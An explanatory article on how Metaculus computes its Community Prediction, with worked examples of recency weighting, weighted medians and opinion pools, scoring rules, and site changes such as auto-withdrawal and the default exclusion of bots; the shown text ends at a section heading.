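# How the Metaculus Community Prediction is calculated and how it has changed

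## What the Community Prediction is

Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and quantities, such as who will be Japan's next prime minister or when humans will land on Mars. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it, and it has collected forecasts for about a decade. For each question the site shows a headline number, the Community Prediction. Metaculus computes it by taking the latest forecast of everyone who has a forecast in place and combining these, with more weight on the recent ones. If the question is whether something will happen, the result is a single probability, say 35%. (A second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, weighted forecasters by their track record. Metaculus retired it in November 2024.)

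On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Metaculus has no shares or stakes, according to *Less Noise, More Truth*, its introduction to its method. Forecasters enter their probabilities and can win a place on a leaderboard, a medal or, in some tournaments, cash.

A prediction market combines opinions through trading, and a trader with more money can push the price further. Nobody trades on Metaculus, so the company has to choose a formula for combining forecasts. The formula determines, for instance, how much a month-old forecast counts and how far one extreme forecast can move the Community Prediction.

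The published rules and the website's public code show what the site computes. Announcements show what Metaculus changed and the reasons it gave. Judging how good the prediction is requires studies of resolved questions, those whose outcome Metaculus has recorded.

### Questions and forecasts

A Metaculus question has an opening date, a closing date and written criteria for deciding the answer. Forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like until the question closes, and each forecast stands until they revise it. Staff then resolve the question against the criteria. If events are too unclear to decide the answer, staff resolve the question as "Ambiguous", and if it relied on a false assumption, they annul it. Nobody gets a score in either case.

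The simplest type is the binary question, which resolves Yes or No. The forecaster gives a probability of Yes between 0.1% and 99.9%, the limits in Metaculus's instructions for newcomers. A multiple-choice question has several options, exactly one of which will turn out right, and the forecaster spreads 100% across them. A question group, which is easy to confuse with a multiple-choice question, is a set of separate questions on one page. Each has its own Community Prediction, so the predictions need not add up to 100% even when only one of the outcomes can occur.

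The answer to a numeric or date question could be any value in a range, so the forecaster submits a probability distribution over the whole range. There are two standard ways to draw one. A *probability density* shows how concentrated the probability is around each value. A *cumulative distribution* shows, for each value, the probability that the answer will be at or below it.

Suppose a question asks what share of the vote a candidate will get. The answer must lie between 0% and 100%, and a forecaster divides the probability like this:

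| Vote share | Probability | Density, per percentage point | Cumulative probability at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40% | 10% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 40 to 50% | 50% | 5% | 60% |
| 50 to 60% | 30% | 3% | 90% |
| 60 to 100% | 10% | 0.25% | 100% |

The first and last bands each hold 10% of the probability, but both are wide, so the density there is low. The forecaster's median is a vote share of 48%, where the cumulative column passes 50%, because the first 40 points of vote share hold 10% of the probability and the next eight points hold 5% each. By the same arithmetic, the 25th percentile is 43% and the 75th is 55%.

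On the site, the forecaster shapes a bell curve with sliders and can combine up to five curves with different weights. Programs can also submit forecasts, usually as a list of 201 cumulative probabilities at evenly spaced points along the question's scale, according to SkillsCat's *Metaculus API*, a third-party guide to the site's programming interface. A third kind of range question, the discrete question, covers quantities that come in steps, such as the number of rainy days in a month.

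Some ranges have open ends, which let forecasters also put probability outside them. One example is the Metaculus question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be ...*, which asks how long after a weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) the first superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions, will arrive. In January 2025, with 231 forecasters, the Community Prediction had a median of 20.9 months, a 25th percentile of 5.3 months and a 75th percentile of 114.5 months. Another 15.6% of the probability lay beyond the top of the range, 360 months (30 years). Quoting only the median would leave out most of this information.

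### Why combine forecasts, and how

Metaculus gives the usual argument for combining forecasts, which is that each person has some separate information and biases, and the biases tend to cancel when many people forecast. It adds that this fails if the whole group is biased in the same way. For example, averaging a thousand forecasts will not help if everyone has read the same misleading article.

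As evidence that the cancelling works, Metaculus points to an annual contest with thousands of participants, run with the blog Astral Codex Ten. The Community Prediction scored better than 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and better than 97.7% in 2024. Metaculus chose these results for an introduction to its own product, but they fit the argument that only a few individuals beat the combined forecast.

Forecasts can be combined in more than one way, and the choice matters most when one forecaster disagrees sharply with the rest. If five people forecast 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 20% on a binary question, the mean and the median (the middle value once the forecasts are in order) are both 15%. If the last forecaster then switches from 20% to 90%, the mean rises to 29%, which is higher than four of the five forecasts, while the median stays at 15%.

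For binary questions, Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It wants the number to follow big changes of opinion but remain "fairly insensitive to outliers". That is a sensible protection against typing errors, jokes and attempts to manipulate the number on a site where anyone can sign up. But a forecaster at 90%, far above the rest, may be the only one who has seen that morning's news, and the median barely moves until others change their forecasts too.

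### Scoring a forecast

Whether the median or the mean did better in a case like this depends on the outcome and the scoring rule. Studies of Metaculus mostly use two scoring rules.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 80% on a question that resolves Yes scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

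The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a 99% forecast, which scores −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it does not. Raising the forecast to 99.9% adds less than 0.01 to the score if the event happens and subtracts another 2.3 if it does not. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

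Both are *proper* scores, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the score were just the probability given to the actual outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster would average 0.72 by honestly answering 17%, but 0.80 by answering 5%. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54. A site that wants to combine people's beliefs needs a proper score, since otherwise forecasters could score better by misreporting what they believe.

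Here are both scores for the five forecasters above, after one of them has moved to 90%:

| Combined forecast | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Log, if Yes | Log, if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 | −1.90 | −0.16 |
| Mean, 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 | −1.24 | −0.34 |

The mean scores better than the median only if the event happens. Under the Brier score, the mean has the better expected score when the true chance of the event is above 22%, halfway between the two forecasts. Which method Metaculus should use therefore depends on how often the lone dissenter is right, and only a large set of resolved questions can show that.

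The mean's Brier score is always better than the average of the individual Brier scores, by exactly the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean). In this example the difference is 0.094 whichever way the question resolves. The median can score worse than that average. If the event happens, it scores 0.72 here, while the five forecasters average 0.60.

For numeric and date questions, the log score uses the density at the value that occurred. In the vote-share example, a result of 47% falls where the density is five times that of a flat distribution over the range. If the whole range is treated as one unit wide, the score is ln 5, or about 1.6. Log scores on these questions can therefore be positive. Metaculus adds a small uniform component to every distribution so that a surprise result doesn't produce an extreme score.

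Metaculus bases all its own scores on the log score and averages them over the time a question is open, so a forecast that stands for a day counts 24 times as much as one that stands for an hour. Timing also affects the figures people quote for the whole site. In the discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a reader noticed that Metaculus' track record page showed a Brier score of 0.092, much lower than the figure in the post. The reply was that the page, by default, used forecasts as they stood at resolution, when much of the uncertainty has usually gone. With "all times" selected, the score was 0.126 for questions resolved by 13 March 2023, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

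### The hidden period

Metaculus does not show the Community Prediction when a question first opens. It says that doing so would give the first forecasts too much influence, because they could anchor later ones. Combining forecasts works when forecasters' errors are independent enough to cancel out. If the second forecaster starts from the first one's 70% and adjusts it a little, they share much of the same error, and their two forecasts contain less information than two independent ones would.

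Metaculus has changed how long it hides the Community Prediction. In *Platform update thread*, a running list of changes to the site, Anthony recorded that by December 2019 it was hidden for 48 hours or until ten predictions had been made, whichever came first. One person could make all ten predictions. From March 2020, the site waited until ten different users had forecast.

The current explanation doesn't specify how long the Community Prediction stays hidden, only that it is "for a while". The site stores a separate reveal time for each question, and the wait can be long. RyanBeck's *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* (2022), a group of questions in a tournament with a $20,000 prize pool, included one about growth up to 2023. That question opened on 19 October 2022, and its reveal time was 18 November, about 29 and a half days later. The stored history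 of the combined forecast starts on 20 October, with one forecaster, and the count had reached eight by 29 October. The first weeks of a downloaded history may therefore reflect only a few people, so it helps to check the forecaster count before treating them as the view of a crowd.

Metaculus has a further reason to hide the Community Prediction in tournaments. It beats most individuals, so a participant could earn decent scores by copying it. Metaculus therefore hides it for a significant period at the start of many tournament questions, and has sometimes made that period count for half or even all of the credit for having a forecast in place. The announcement *Metaculus launches quarterly cup tournament* promised an extended hidden period on many questions, to help identify and reward exceptional forecasters. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one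 moment. Unless Metaculus states otherwise, that moment is when the Community Prediction is revealed, so forecasters have not yet been able to use it.

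## How the number is calculated

Metaculus starts with each person's current forecast, excluding bots by default. It numbers these forecasts from n = 1 for the oldest to n = N for the newest, where N is the number of forecasters. Each forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. Metaculus then combines the weighted forecasts using a method that depends on the type of question.

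### Binary questions

Suppose five people have forecast 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 80%, in that order.

| Forecast | Rank (n) | e^√n | Share of total weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 (oldest) | 2.72 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 2 | 4.11 | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| 40% | 3 | 5.65 | 19.3% | 42.7% |
| 70% | 4 | 7.39 | 25.3% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 5 (newest) | 9.36 | 32.0% | 100% |

The Community Prediction on a binary question is the *weighted median* of the forecasts. Metaculus sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches half of the total weight. Here the sum passes 50% at the fourth forecast, so the Community Prediction is 70%. With equal weights it would be 40%.

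If the person at 20% submits 20% again, that forecast becomes the newest and the other four each drop a rank. Counting up from the lowest forecast, the shares are now 32.0% for the forecast of 20%, 9.3% for 30% and 14.1% for 40%, which takes the total past half. The Community Prediction falls from 70% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. It moves so far because nobody in this group has a forecast between 40% and 70%. Larger groups usually have smaller gaps between forecasts, but the prediction can still jump like this when a group has split into two camps.

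The instructions for MetaculR, a package for analysing Metaculus data in the programming language R, use question 8997 as a real example. The median was 72% with recency weights and 78% without them, so the recent forecasts must have been lower than the older ones. The average was 72% with the weights and 77% without them. On that question, favouring recent forecasts mattered much more than the choice between a median and an average.

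The Community Prediction is labeled "recency_weighted" in downloaded forecasts, according to christian's notice to programmers, *Updates to Metaculus API*.

### How many new forecasts it takes to move the number

Metaculus says that about √N forecasters need to predict or update to change the Community Prediction substantially on a question that already has N. This follows from the weights. A forecast k places behind the newest has rank N − k, so its weight as a fraction of the newest forecast's weight is

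e^(√(N−k) − √N).

The difference between the two square roots equals k divided by their sum. When k is small compared with N, that sum is close to 2√N, so the fraction is about

e^(−k/(2√N)).

A forecast therefore loses influence at a rate that depends on √N. With 100 forecasters, its weight relative to the newest has halved once 13 or 14 other people have forecast after it. Here is how the weight is distributed for three sizes of crowd:

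| Forecasters (N) | Share of the newest forecast | Share of the newest √N forecasts | Newest forecasts needed for more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 48% (5 forecasts) | 6 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 43% (10 forecasts) | 13 |
| 400 | 2.6% | 41% (20 forecasts) | 26 |

In very large crowds, the newest √N forecasts hold about 39% of the total weight, and it takes about 1.4√N to hold a majority. So √N is a rough guide to how many new forecasts will move the Community Prediction, but that many forecasters can't set it on their own. If ten forecasters out of 100 all move above everyone else, the weighted median rises only to the 88th percentile of the other 90, counted by weight. If three more joined them, the median could move into the group's own range.

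Each forecaster has only one forecast in the calculation, and each update replaces the last. Someone who updates ten times in an afternoon, on a question with 100 forecasters, can therefore never hold more than 5.4% of the weight.

Because the Community Prediction favours recent forecasts, it uses less of the crowd than the forecaster count suggests. The oldest 50 of 100 forecasts together hold less than 4% of the weight. A standard measure of the loss, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 34 here. If all forecasters were equally accurate and their errors independent, a weighted average of 100 forecasts would be about as precise as a plain average of 34. Favouring recent forecasts may still be worthwhile when news arrives often, since old forecasts are then out of date, but on a question where nothing has happened it mostly discards useful opinions.

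The formula uses only the order of the forecasts, not the time between them. On a question with 100 forecasters, a forecast loses half its relative weight once 14 people have forecast after it, whether that takes a day or a year. If no new forecasts come in, the weights don't change, so the number can reflect opinions that are months or years old for as long as those forecasts stand. The dates of the last few forecasts are therefore worth checking before quoting the number as forecasters' current view.

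### Numeric and date questions

When each forecast is a whole distribution, the site averages the cumulative distributions point by point, using the same recency weights. Write Fₙ(x) for the probability that the forecaster with rank n gives to an answer at or below x, and wₙ for that forecaster's weight. The combined distribution is then

F(x) = Σ wₙFₙ(x) / Σ wₙ.

This is a *weighted mixture*, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool. Yu, Taylor and Meng describe it as the most common way to combine the probability judgements of several experts. If the range has an open end, the mixture also averages the probability that forecasters put beyond that end.

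The headline number is the median of the mixture, which can differ a lot from a combination of the forecasters' own medians. Suppose forecasters with 40% of the weight expect an event between 2030 and 2034 and spread their probability evenly over those years. The rest, with 60% of the weight, spread theirs evenly from 2040 to 2050. The cumulative probability reaches 0.4 in 2034, stays there until 2040 and then rises by 0.06 a year. It passes 0.5 at about 2041.7, which is the Community Prediction. The two groups' medians are 2032 and 2045, and their weighted average is 2039.8, a date to which neither group gave any probability.

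The mixture's 25th and 75th percentiles are about 2032.5 and 2045.8. This interval is far wider than either camp's because the mixture treats disagreement between forecasters as uncertainty. Its variance is the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. Yu and colleagues count dispersion among the method's significant problems. Some of the extra width is reasonable, since disagreement among informed people suggests that the answer is hard to know. But if each forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, adding their disagreement can make the combined forecast too wide.

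In the 2023 question in RyanBeck's group on economic growth, the interval widened as people joined. The site stores each value as a position between 0 and 1 along the question's range, which ran from −5% to 10%. Converted to growth rates, the central interval was 1.6% to 2.4% with one forecaster and 1.3% to 2.7% with eight, while the centre stayed close to 2.0%. Later forecasters may also have been less certain than the first, so disagreement may not explain all of the widening.

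The weighted median on binary questions is the same operation applied to single points. A forecast of 70% counts as a distribution with all its probability at 70%, so its cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 1 there. F(x) is then the share of the weight on forecasts at or below x, which is the running total in the five-forecaster table, and the median of F is the weighted median.

But a binary forecast is also a distribution over two answers, Yes and No. Mixing the five forecasts as Metaculus mixes date forecasts would give their weighted average, 57%, instead of their weighted median, 70%. So Metaculus treats a minority differently on the two types of question. Suppose it asked the two camps above whether the event will happen before 2035. The camp with 40% of the weight would answer close to 100% and the other close to 0%, so the weighted median would be close to 0%. The mixture on the date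 question gives the same outcome a probability of 40%. A binary question and a date question about the same event can therefore give very different probabilities, even if the same people forecast on both and their forecasts are consistent.

There is also an argument against using the mixture's median as the headline number. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* discusses a question about how many monkeypox infections there would be in 2022. The Community Prediction, based on 203 forecasters, was about 248,000. The same mixture gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million, and the author calculated a mean of about 1.7 million, seven times the headline number. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean was about 2,300. The mean is often more useful for deciding how much to spend on preparing for an outbreak, because a small chance of a huge outbreak may account for most of the expected harm.

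The mean depends on the part of the distribution that forecasters probably think about least. The author had ignored everything above the 95th percentile, and including values up to the 99th raised the mean to 4.7 million. The author suspected that few forecasters had considered whether such a figure was sensible. The author did not object to how Metaculus combines the distributions, but suggested showing the mean next to the median on questions with a logarithmic scale. The suggestion seems arithmetically sound to me, because the mean and median measure different things and both can be calculated from the mixture.

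### Multiple-choice questions

*Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes a button that helps forecasters make their probabilities add up to exactly 100%. If they add up to 98.5%, the button distributes the missing 1.5% proportionally across the options. The Community Prediction also has to add up to 100%, but Metaculus's published steps don't explain how the site ensures this.

With two options there is no difficulty, because the medians add up to 100% by themselves. With three or more they need not. Take three forecasters with equal weights:

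| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Median, scaled up to 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 33% | 37% | 30% | 100% |

The site could take the median for each option and scale the results to add up to 100%, or it could take averages, which always add up to 100%. Scaling keeps some of the median's resistance to outliers, but it can produce odd numbers. Option A ends up at 40% here, although two of the three forecasters gave it 20% or less. With averages, forecaster 3's lone 70% raises option C to 30%. The effect of a lone dissenter on a multiple-choice question therefore depends on which method the site uses.

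### An example that does not fit

Metaculus illustrates withdrawal with three forecasters on a five-day question. Alex forecasts 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after day 3. Cedar joins on day 2 and forecasts 20%.

| Days | Standing forecasts | Community Prediction in the example | Weighted median with e^√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 60% | 70% | 60% or 80%, whichever is newer |
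| 2 and 3 | 80%, 60%, 20% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 and 5 | 80%, 20% | 50% | 20% |

The example fits the formula with three forecasters but not with two. With two, the newer forecast gets 60% of the weight, so it is the weighted median. On days 4 and 5, the formula would therefore give Cedar's 20%, while the example gives 50%. A weighted average would give 44%. The example's figures for two forecasters match equal weights, which put the median halfway between the two forecasts.

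Metaculus may have simplified the example, or the site may use equal weights when there are very few forecasts. Equal weights would be sensible, since otherwise the second forecast would override the first, but the published steps include no such exception. This unexplained discrepancy matters little to most readers, who rarely see a Community Prediction based on two people, but anyone recalculating a question's early history would need to check the two-forecaster case against the site's code.

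### One person, one vote

Each person on Metaculus gets one forecast per question, however much they know about it. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a friend of the author who found the site hard to take seriously because "you can't size your bets". The friend was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether would not collapse in 2021, and could have offered to bet a large sum at 10% on a market, but on Metaculus the friend's forecast counted no more than one from somebody who knew nothing about Tether.

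Because the Community Prediction is a weighted median, forecasters usually can't express greater confidence by being more extreme. If the Community Prediction is 30%, a new forecast of 1% lowers it exactly as much as a new forecast of 10% would, as long as the new median is somebody else's forecast above 10%. This is usually the case when there are many forecasters. The weights depend on timing, so a casual visitor who forecasts today outweighs an expert who made a careful forecast last month. On numeric questions, a confident forecaster can submit a narrow distribution, which shows up as a peak in the mixture but carries no more total weight than a broad one.

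The reply, which the post accepts, is that giving each person one vote and taking the median mostly filters out people who are joking or badly wrong. Letting users put more weight behind their own forecasts would help the Tether expert and a confident crank equally. The post proposes penalizing wrong forecasts heavily, as a market does. Metaculus has no stakes, so it can't penalize overconfidence that way, and I think equal votes are therefore the safer rule for a site that anyone can join.

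Metaculus could instead give more weight to forecasters with good records. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* examines a version of this, picking a few accomplished forecasters from the larger pool. A commenter there argued that a fair comparison should take cost into account, with five very good forecasters at $200 an hour on one side and 200 anonymous volunteers working for almost nothing on the other. The commenter didn't know which was better value and had never seen good data on it.

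## What Metaculus has changed, and why

Metaculus has weighted forecasts by e^√n since at least 2021 and has announced no change to that rule since then. The changes it has made have mostly affected which forecasts the formula combines. Several of them address the problem that many people forecast once and don't come back.

| Date | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Launch of the Metaculus Prediction | A separate aggregate |
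| April 2020 | Narrower distributions on numeric and date questions | What forecasters can submit |
| February 2023 | Reaffirm button | The order of the forecasts |
| About December 2023 | Multiple-choice questions | A new type of prediction |
| October 2024 | Rewritten, open-source site | Code, display and data names |
| November 2024 | End of the Metaculus Prediction | A separate aggregate |
| By February 2025 | Voluntary withdrawal | Which forecasts count |
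| June 2025 | Announcement on auto-withdrawal | Which forecasts count |
| By September 2025 | Exclusion of bots by default | Which forecasts count |

### The first years

It is unclear when recency weighting began. The list of updates that Anthony kept until November 2020 doesn't include its introduction. christian's notes for programmers list data fields due for removal in 2024, including a recency-weighted Community Prediction and an unweighted one, both labelled "v2". The label could mean that there was an earlier method of calculation, or it could refer only to a second version of the data format.

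In 2017 visitors could see the Community Prediction before making their own forecast. In the comments on his Slate Star Codex post from that year, *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?*, Scott Alexander complained that he had to cover the screen with his hand to avoid seeing it. Aguirre replied that Metaculus had thought about hiding the number until enough people had forecast, which a market can't do because it always has a standing price. Metaculus had introduced a hidden period by December 2019. Aguirre also suggested a switch for people who never wanted to see the number, and the site now has one.

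Two changes in April 2020 matter to anyone using old data. Metaculus began to accept distributions three times narrower than before on numeric and date questions, so the combined distribution could have sharper peaks even though the method of combining stayed the same. Anthony gave no reason for the change, but encouraged anyone "feeling bullish" to update. At the same time, Metaculus fixed an error that had sometimes made the Community Prediction on the track record page differ from the one on the question's own page.

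### The Metaculus Prediction

In June 2017 Metaculus launched a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which took account of forecasters' past results. Explaining the idea to Slate Star Codex that August, Aguirre said that a site with enough people, questions and data can identify its best forecasters and correct for systematic errors. For example, if events forecast at 80% had happened 90% of the time, the site could raise future forecasts of 80%.

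Metaculus describes the Metaculus Prediction as "a sophisticated model to calibrate and weight each user". The Community Prediction weights forecasts only by when they arrived, whereas the Metaculus Prediction also weighted them by who made them.

Measuring skill was difficult. The discussion under *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes a reputation score that changed whenever a question resolved, based on a forecaster's points relative to others. Late forecasts usually earned fewer points. If the average forecaster on a question earned 20 points and a latecomer earned 3, the latecomer's reputation fell, however accurate the forecast was. Yet recency weighting gave late forecasts more influence.

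Metaculus extended the Metaculus Prediction to numeric and date questions on 5 April 2020. Anthony said this version was "fairly simple" and not much better than the Community Prediction, and promised to improve the algorithms. Most visitors couldn't see the Metaculus Prediction while a question was open, because access required reaching a certain level and spending tachyons, the site's internal currency.

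Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and it now appears only in the Aggregation Explorer, a tool for viewing different aggregates. The FAQ gives the date but no reason. One likely reason is that the system was complicated, few users could check it by hand, and it was barely more accurate than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. Around the time of the 2024 rewrite, Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus wrote that the company wanted a new method that was "simple, legible, accurate, and robust to manipulation and noise".

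Weighting by skill may still be a good idea, even though Metaculus retired this system. *Christian's Shortform* reports results from a Metaculus flu tournament that ran from October 2023 to March 2024. Researchers compared an equally weighted average of the forecasts with one that favoured forecasters with better results. The second tended to be more accurate on the timing and size of the peak in hospital admissions in ten US states. The researchers suggested that it may have correctly given experienced forecasters more weight. The Community Prediction doesn't take forecasters' results or experience into account.

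### How Metaculus has described the formula

In 2021 and 2022, Metaculus described one procedure for every question. The procedure numbered each "predicting player" from the oldest active prediction to the newest, weighted the nth player's prediction in proportion to e^√n, and combined the predictions into "a weighted community distribution function". Metaculus later described the calculation separately for each type of question, and said that the Community Prediction on a binary question was a weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities.

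The later description looks like a clarification, since the older procedure also produces a weighted median on a binary question. The phrase "distribution function" would not have made this clear to most readers.

Metaculus lists the same steps more briefly in its November 2026 FAQ. It adds that questions in a group show "a median or a weighted aggregate", which matches the division between binary and range questions. The term "forecasters" has replaced "players", but the three descriptions are consistent with a single formula.

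### The reaffirm button

In February 2023 Metaculus added a button that resubmits a person's existing forecast as a new one. The announcement, *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, explained that both aggregates favoured recent forecasts, so updating or reaffirming forecasts should make the aggregates more accurate. Forecasters could also sort their questions by the age of their last forecast to find those that needed attention.

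Reaffirming a forecast takes one click and can greatly increase its weight. On a question with 100 forecasters, the forecast with rank 50 has 0.3% of the total weight. If its owner reaffirms it, it becomes the newest and its share rises to 5.4%, about 19 times as much.

The button for reaffirming a forecast is an improvement if the forecaster has looked at the news and still agrees with the old number. Without it, an old forecast that its owner had just checked looked the same as one that its owner had forgotten. But Metaculus can't verify that anyone has checked. On a question group, a single click reaffirms all of a person's forecasts, including any they haven't thought about for months. The button also gives more influence to people who visit often, who may not be the best forecasters.

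Reaffirming did not affect a forecaster's own score, so forecasters had little personal reason to do it. Metaculus had tried other ways to bring them back, including paid reminders, introduced in January 2020, which could alert users to a big change in the Community Prediction. christian later announced custom notifications, also meant to keep predictions "fresh".

### Multiple-choice questions and later closing dates

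Metaculus introduced multiple-choice questions around December 2023, according to the list of posts on the EA Forum's *Metaculus* topic page. It wanted them for topics where "one and only one" of several outcomes will occur. Metaculus could already put such outcomes in a question group, but the Community Predictions in a group didn't have to add up to 100%.

Metaculus also changed its advice on when questions should close. It used to recommend closing them half to two-thirds of the way from opening to resolution. On a question lasting a year, the final Community Prediction would have been four to six months old when the question resolved. Metaculus now recommends closing a question about a scheduled event immediately before the event. It attributes the new advice to a change in scoring, probably the new scores it introduced around November 2023. Final predictions on older questions may look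 less accurate than those on recent questions because forecasters had to stop earlier.

### Open source and the 2024 rewrite

Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan (2024), announced on 5 June that the company would make its code public. Turan hoped that outside developers would improve the site and readers would "get more accurate aggregates". Turan also invited researchers to use Metaculus data to test their own ways of combining forecasts.

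Turan also said this hadn't happened sooner because people at the company worried about security, how accessible the code was, and exploits that would let some forecasters game the system. After the new scoring system had run for some time without problems, Turan judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The extra risk to the Community Prediction was probably small, because Metaculus had already published the weights and anyone trying to move the number knew that a late forecast counted for more.

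One commenter expected the code to be too large and interconnected for others to reuse easily. Metaculus (2025) reported that by February 2025 a dozen organisations had copied the code and a third of its contributors came from outside the company. Those figures show interest, but copying the code is much easier than running a forecasting site with it.

The company rebuilt the site before making its code open source. *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced the new version on 7 October, a week after the end of the quarter Turan had promised. Chevalier said the company started again because the old code was delaying new tools and because going open source required "a fresh start".

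A rewrite would have been a natural time to change the formula, but the evidence suggests that Metaculus kept it:

- The notes for programmers from christian give the Community Prediction a new name, "recency_weighted", and a new place in the data. The old data already had a recency-weighted version, so the name described an existing practice.
- The improvements that Metaculus highlighted were to user profiles, notifications and charts.
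- Chevalier listed a new method of combining forecasts among the company's plans, with the rewritten site already "nearly feature-complete".
- In a later analysis of a bot tournament, Metaculus still described the Community Prediction as weighted by recency.

The rewritten code could still handle unusual cases differently, such as a question with only two forecasters. Metaculus simplified or dropped some little-used features in the rewrite, and it might not have announced small differences of this kind. A researcher with histories downloaded before October 2024 could check by comparing them with the histories of the same questions on the new site.

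### Voluntary withdrawal

Chevalier also planned to let people withdraw from questions that no longer interested them, and by February 2025 they could. Metaculus said the option was for forecasters who don't want to be "on the hook" to update. Before the option existed, someone who had lost interest could either keep updating or leave an old forecast in the Community Prediction.

When a user withdraws a forecast, it stops counting toward the Community Prediction, and the user stops earning scores on the question. The forecast still counts for the period before the withdrawal, and the user keeps the scores from that period. Otherwise people could wait until a forecast looked wrong and then erase it. In 2020 Metaculus had a feature called "anti-predicting", which let users remove all their predictions on a question. After a fix that February, this also removed the question from their track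 record.

Withdrawals also change the weights of the remaining forecasts, because Metaculus ranks only the forecasts still in place. Suppose the oldest 50 of 100 forecasters withdraw. They held less than 4% of the weight, but their departure moves the other 50 from ranks 51 to 100 down to ranks 1 to 50, where weights rise by a larger percentage from one rank to the next. The newest forecast's share goes from 5.4% to 7.9%, and the newest nine forecasts now hold a majority of the weight, where it used to take 13. The Community Prediction therefore reacts faster to new forecasts, and a few people can move it more easily.

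### Auto-withdrawal

With voluntary withdrawal, people still had to remember that they had a forecast in place. Metaculus also introduced auto-withdrawal, which removes a forecast unless its owner updates or reaffirms it in time. The announcement, *Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal*, is dated 18 June 2025 on Metaculus's news page. The title mentions updates, so some form of the feature may already have existed.

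By default, a forecast now expires after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is three days on a 30-day question and a year on a ten-year question. Someone who forecasts on the first day and wants to keep a forecast active until the end has to return about nine times. Forecasters can change the percentage in their settings, and Metaculus emails them before a forecast expires.

Metaculus says auto-withdrawal is meant to reduce the effect of "stale forecasts" on both the forecaster's accuracy and the Community Prediction. Auto-withdrawal makes a forecast's age matter, whereas the e^√n rule uses only the order of forecasts.

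Expiration also gives forecasters a personal reason to reaffirm their forecasts. In 2023 the reaffirm button helped only the aggregates. Now a forecaster whose forecast expires earns no score on the question until they submit a new one, and they can't make up the missed time later.

By October 2025 the announcement had 70 comments, more than any of the 29 other items Metaculus had posted since February. The next highest had 38. The change to the defaults affects everyone who makes a forecast and doesn't come back, and there are good reasons to dislike it. An old forecast isn't necessarily out of date. Someone who gives an unlikely event a 1% chance may be just as right six months later, when nothing has happened. Anyone with forecasts on hundreds of questions also has to keep confirming them or change the setting.

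The drawback is that the Community Prediction draws on fewer forecasts. Suppose 100 people forecast on the first day of a one-year question and five more join each month. After six months, the old system would count 130 forecasts. With the default setting, and if nobody returned, only the latest six or so would remain. If all the forecasters were equally accurate and their errors independent, the old prediction would be about as precise as a plain average of 40 forecasts, and the new one as a plain average of five. This is an extreme case, since some people will respond to the emails. The smaller group might still do better if important news had arrived in the fifth month. But on a question with little news, the default removes useful forecasts for little benefit, and a rule that kept forecasts longer when nothing had happened would probably work better.

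### Bots

Bots became a regular part of Metaculus in the third quarter of 2024, when the company launched a tournament comparing them with top human forecasters. Metaculus now leaves bots out of all its aggregates by default. If it counts them on a question, the question's sidebar shows "Include Bots". The FAQ doesn't give the rule's starting date or a reason for it.

The rule was in place by September 2025, when lsabor (2025), a contributor to the site's code, proposed reversing the default for newly created questions. A reviewer approved the code but wanted the product team's agreement before adopting it, and the discussion moved to a private channel. The FAQ still described the exclusion in November 2026.

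The formula provides a good reason to exclude bots. Metaculus has compared 65 of its own bots, which ran on different AI models but used the same prompt. If 65 bots forecast on a question after 100 people had, they would hold about 96% of the weight. They could also easily update every day, which would keep their forecasts more recent than nearly everyone else's. And since they share a prompt, they may share errors, so they would add less independent information than 65 people. As bots improve, excluding them will sacrifice more accuracy, but including them sensibly would require limiting their combined weight as well as changing the default.

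## What tests on past questions show

Resolved questions can be used to test three of Metaculus's choices: giving recent forecasts more weight, using the median on binary questions, and treating good and bad forecasters equally. The results support recency weighting most clearly. Using the median seems to matter much less, and the evidence on equal treatment is mixed.

### Recency weights and the median

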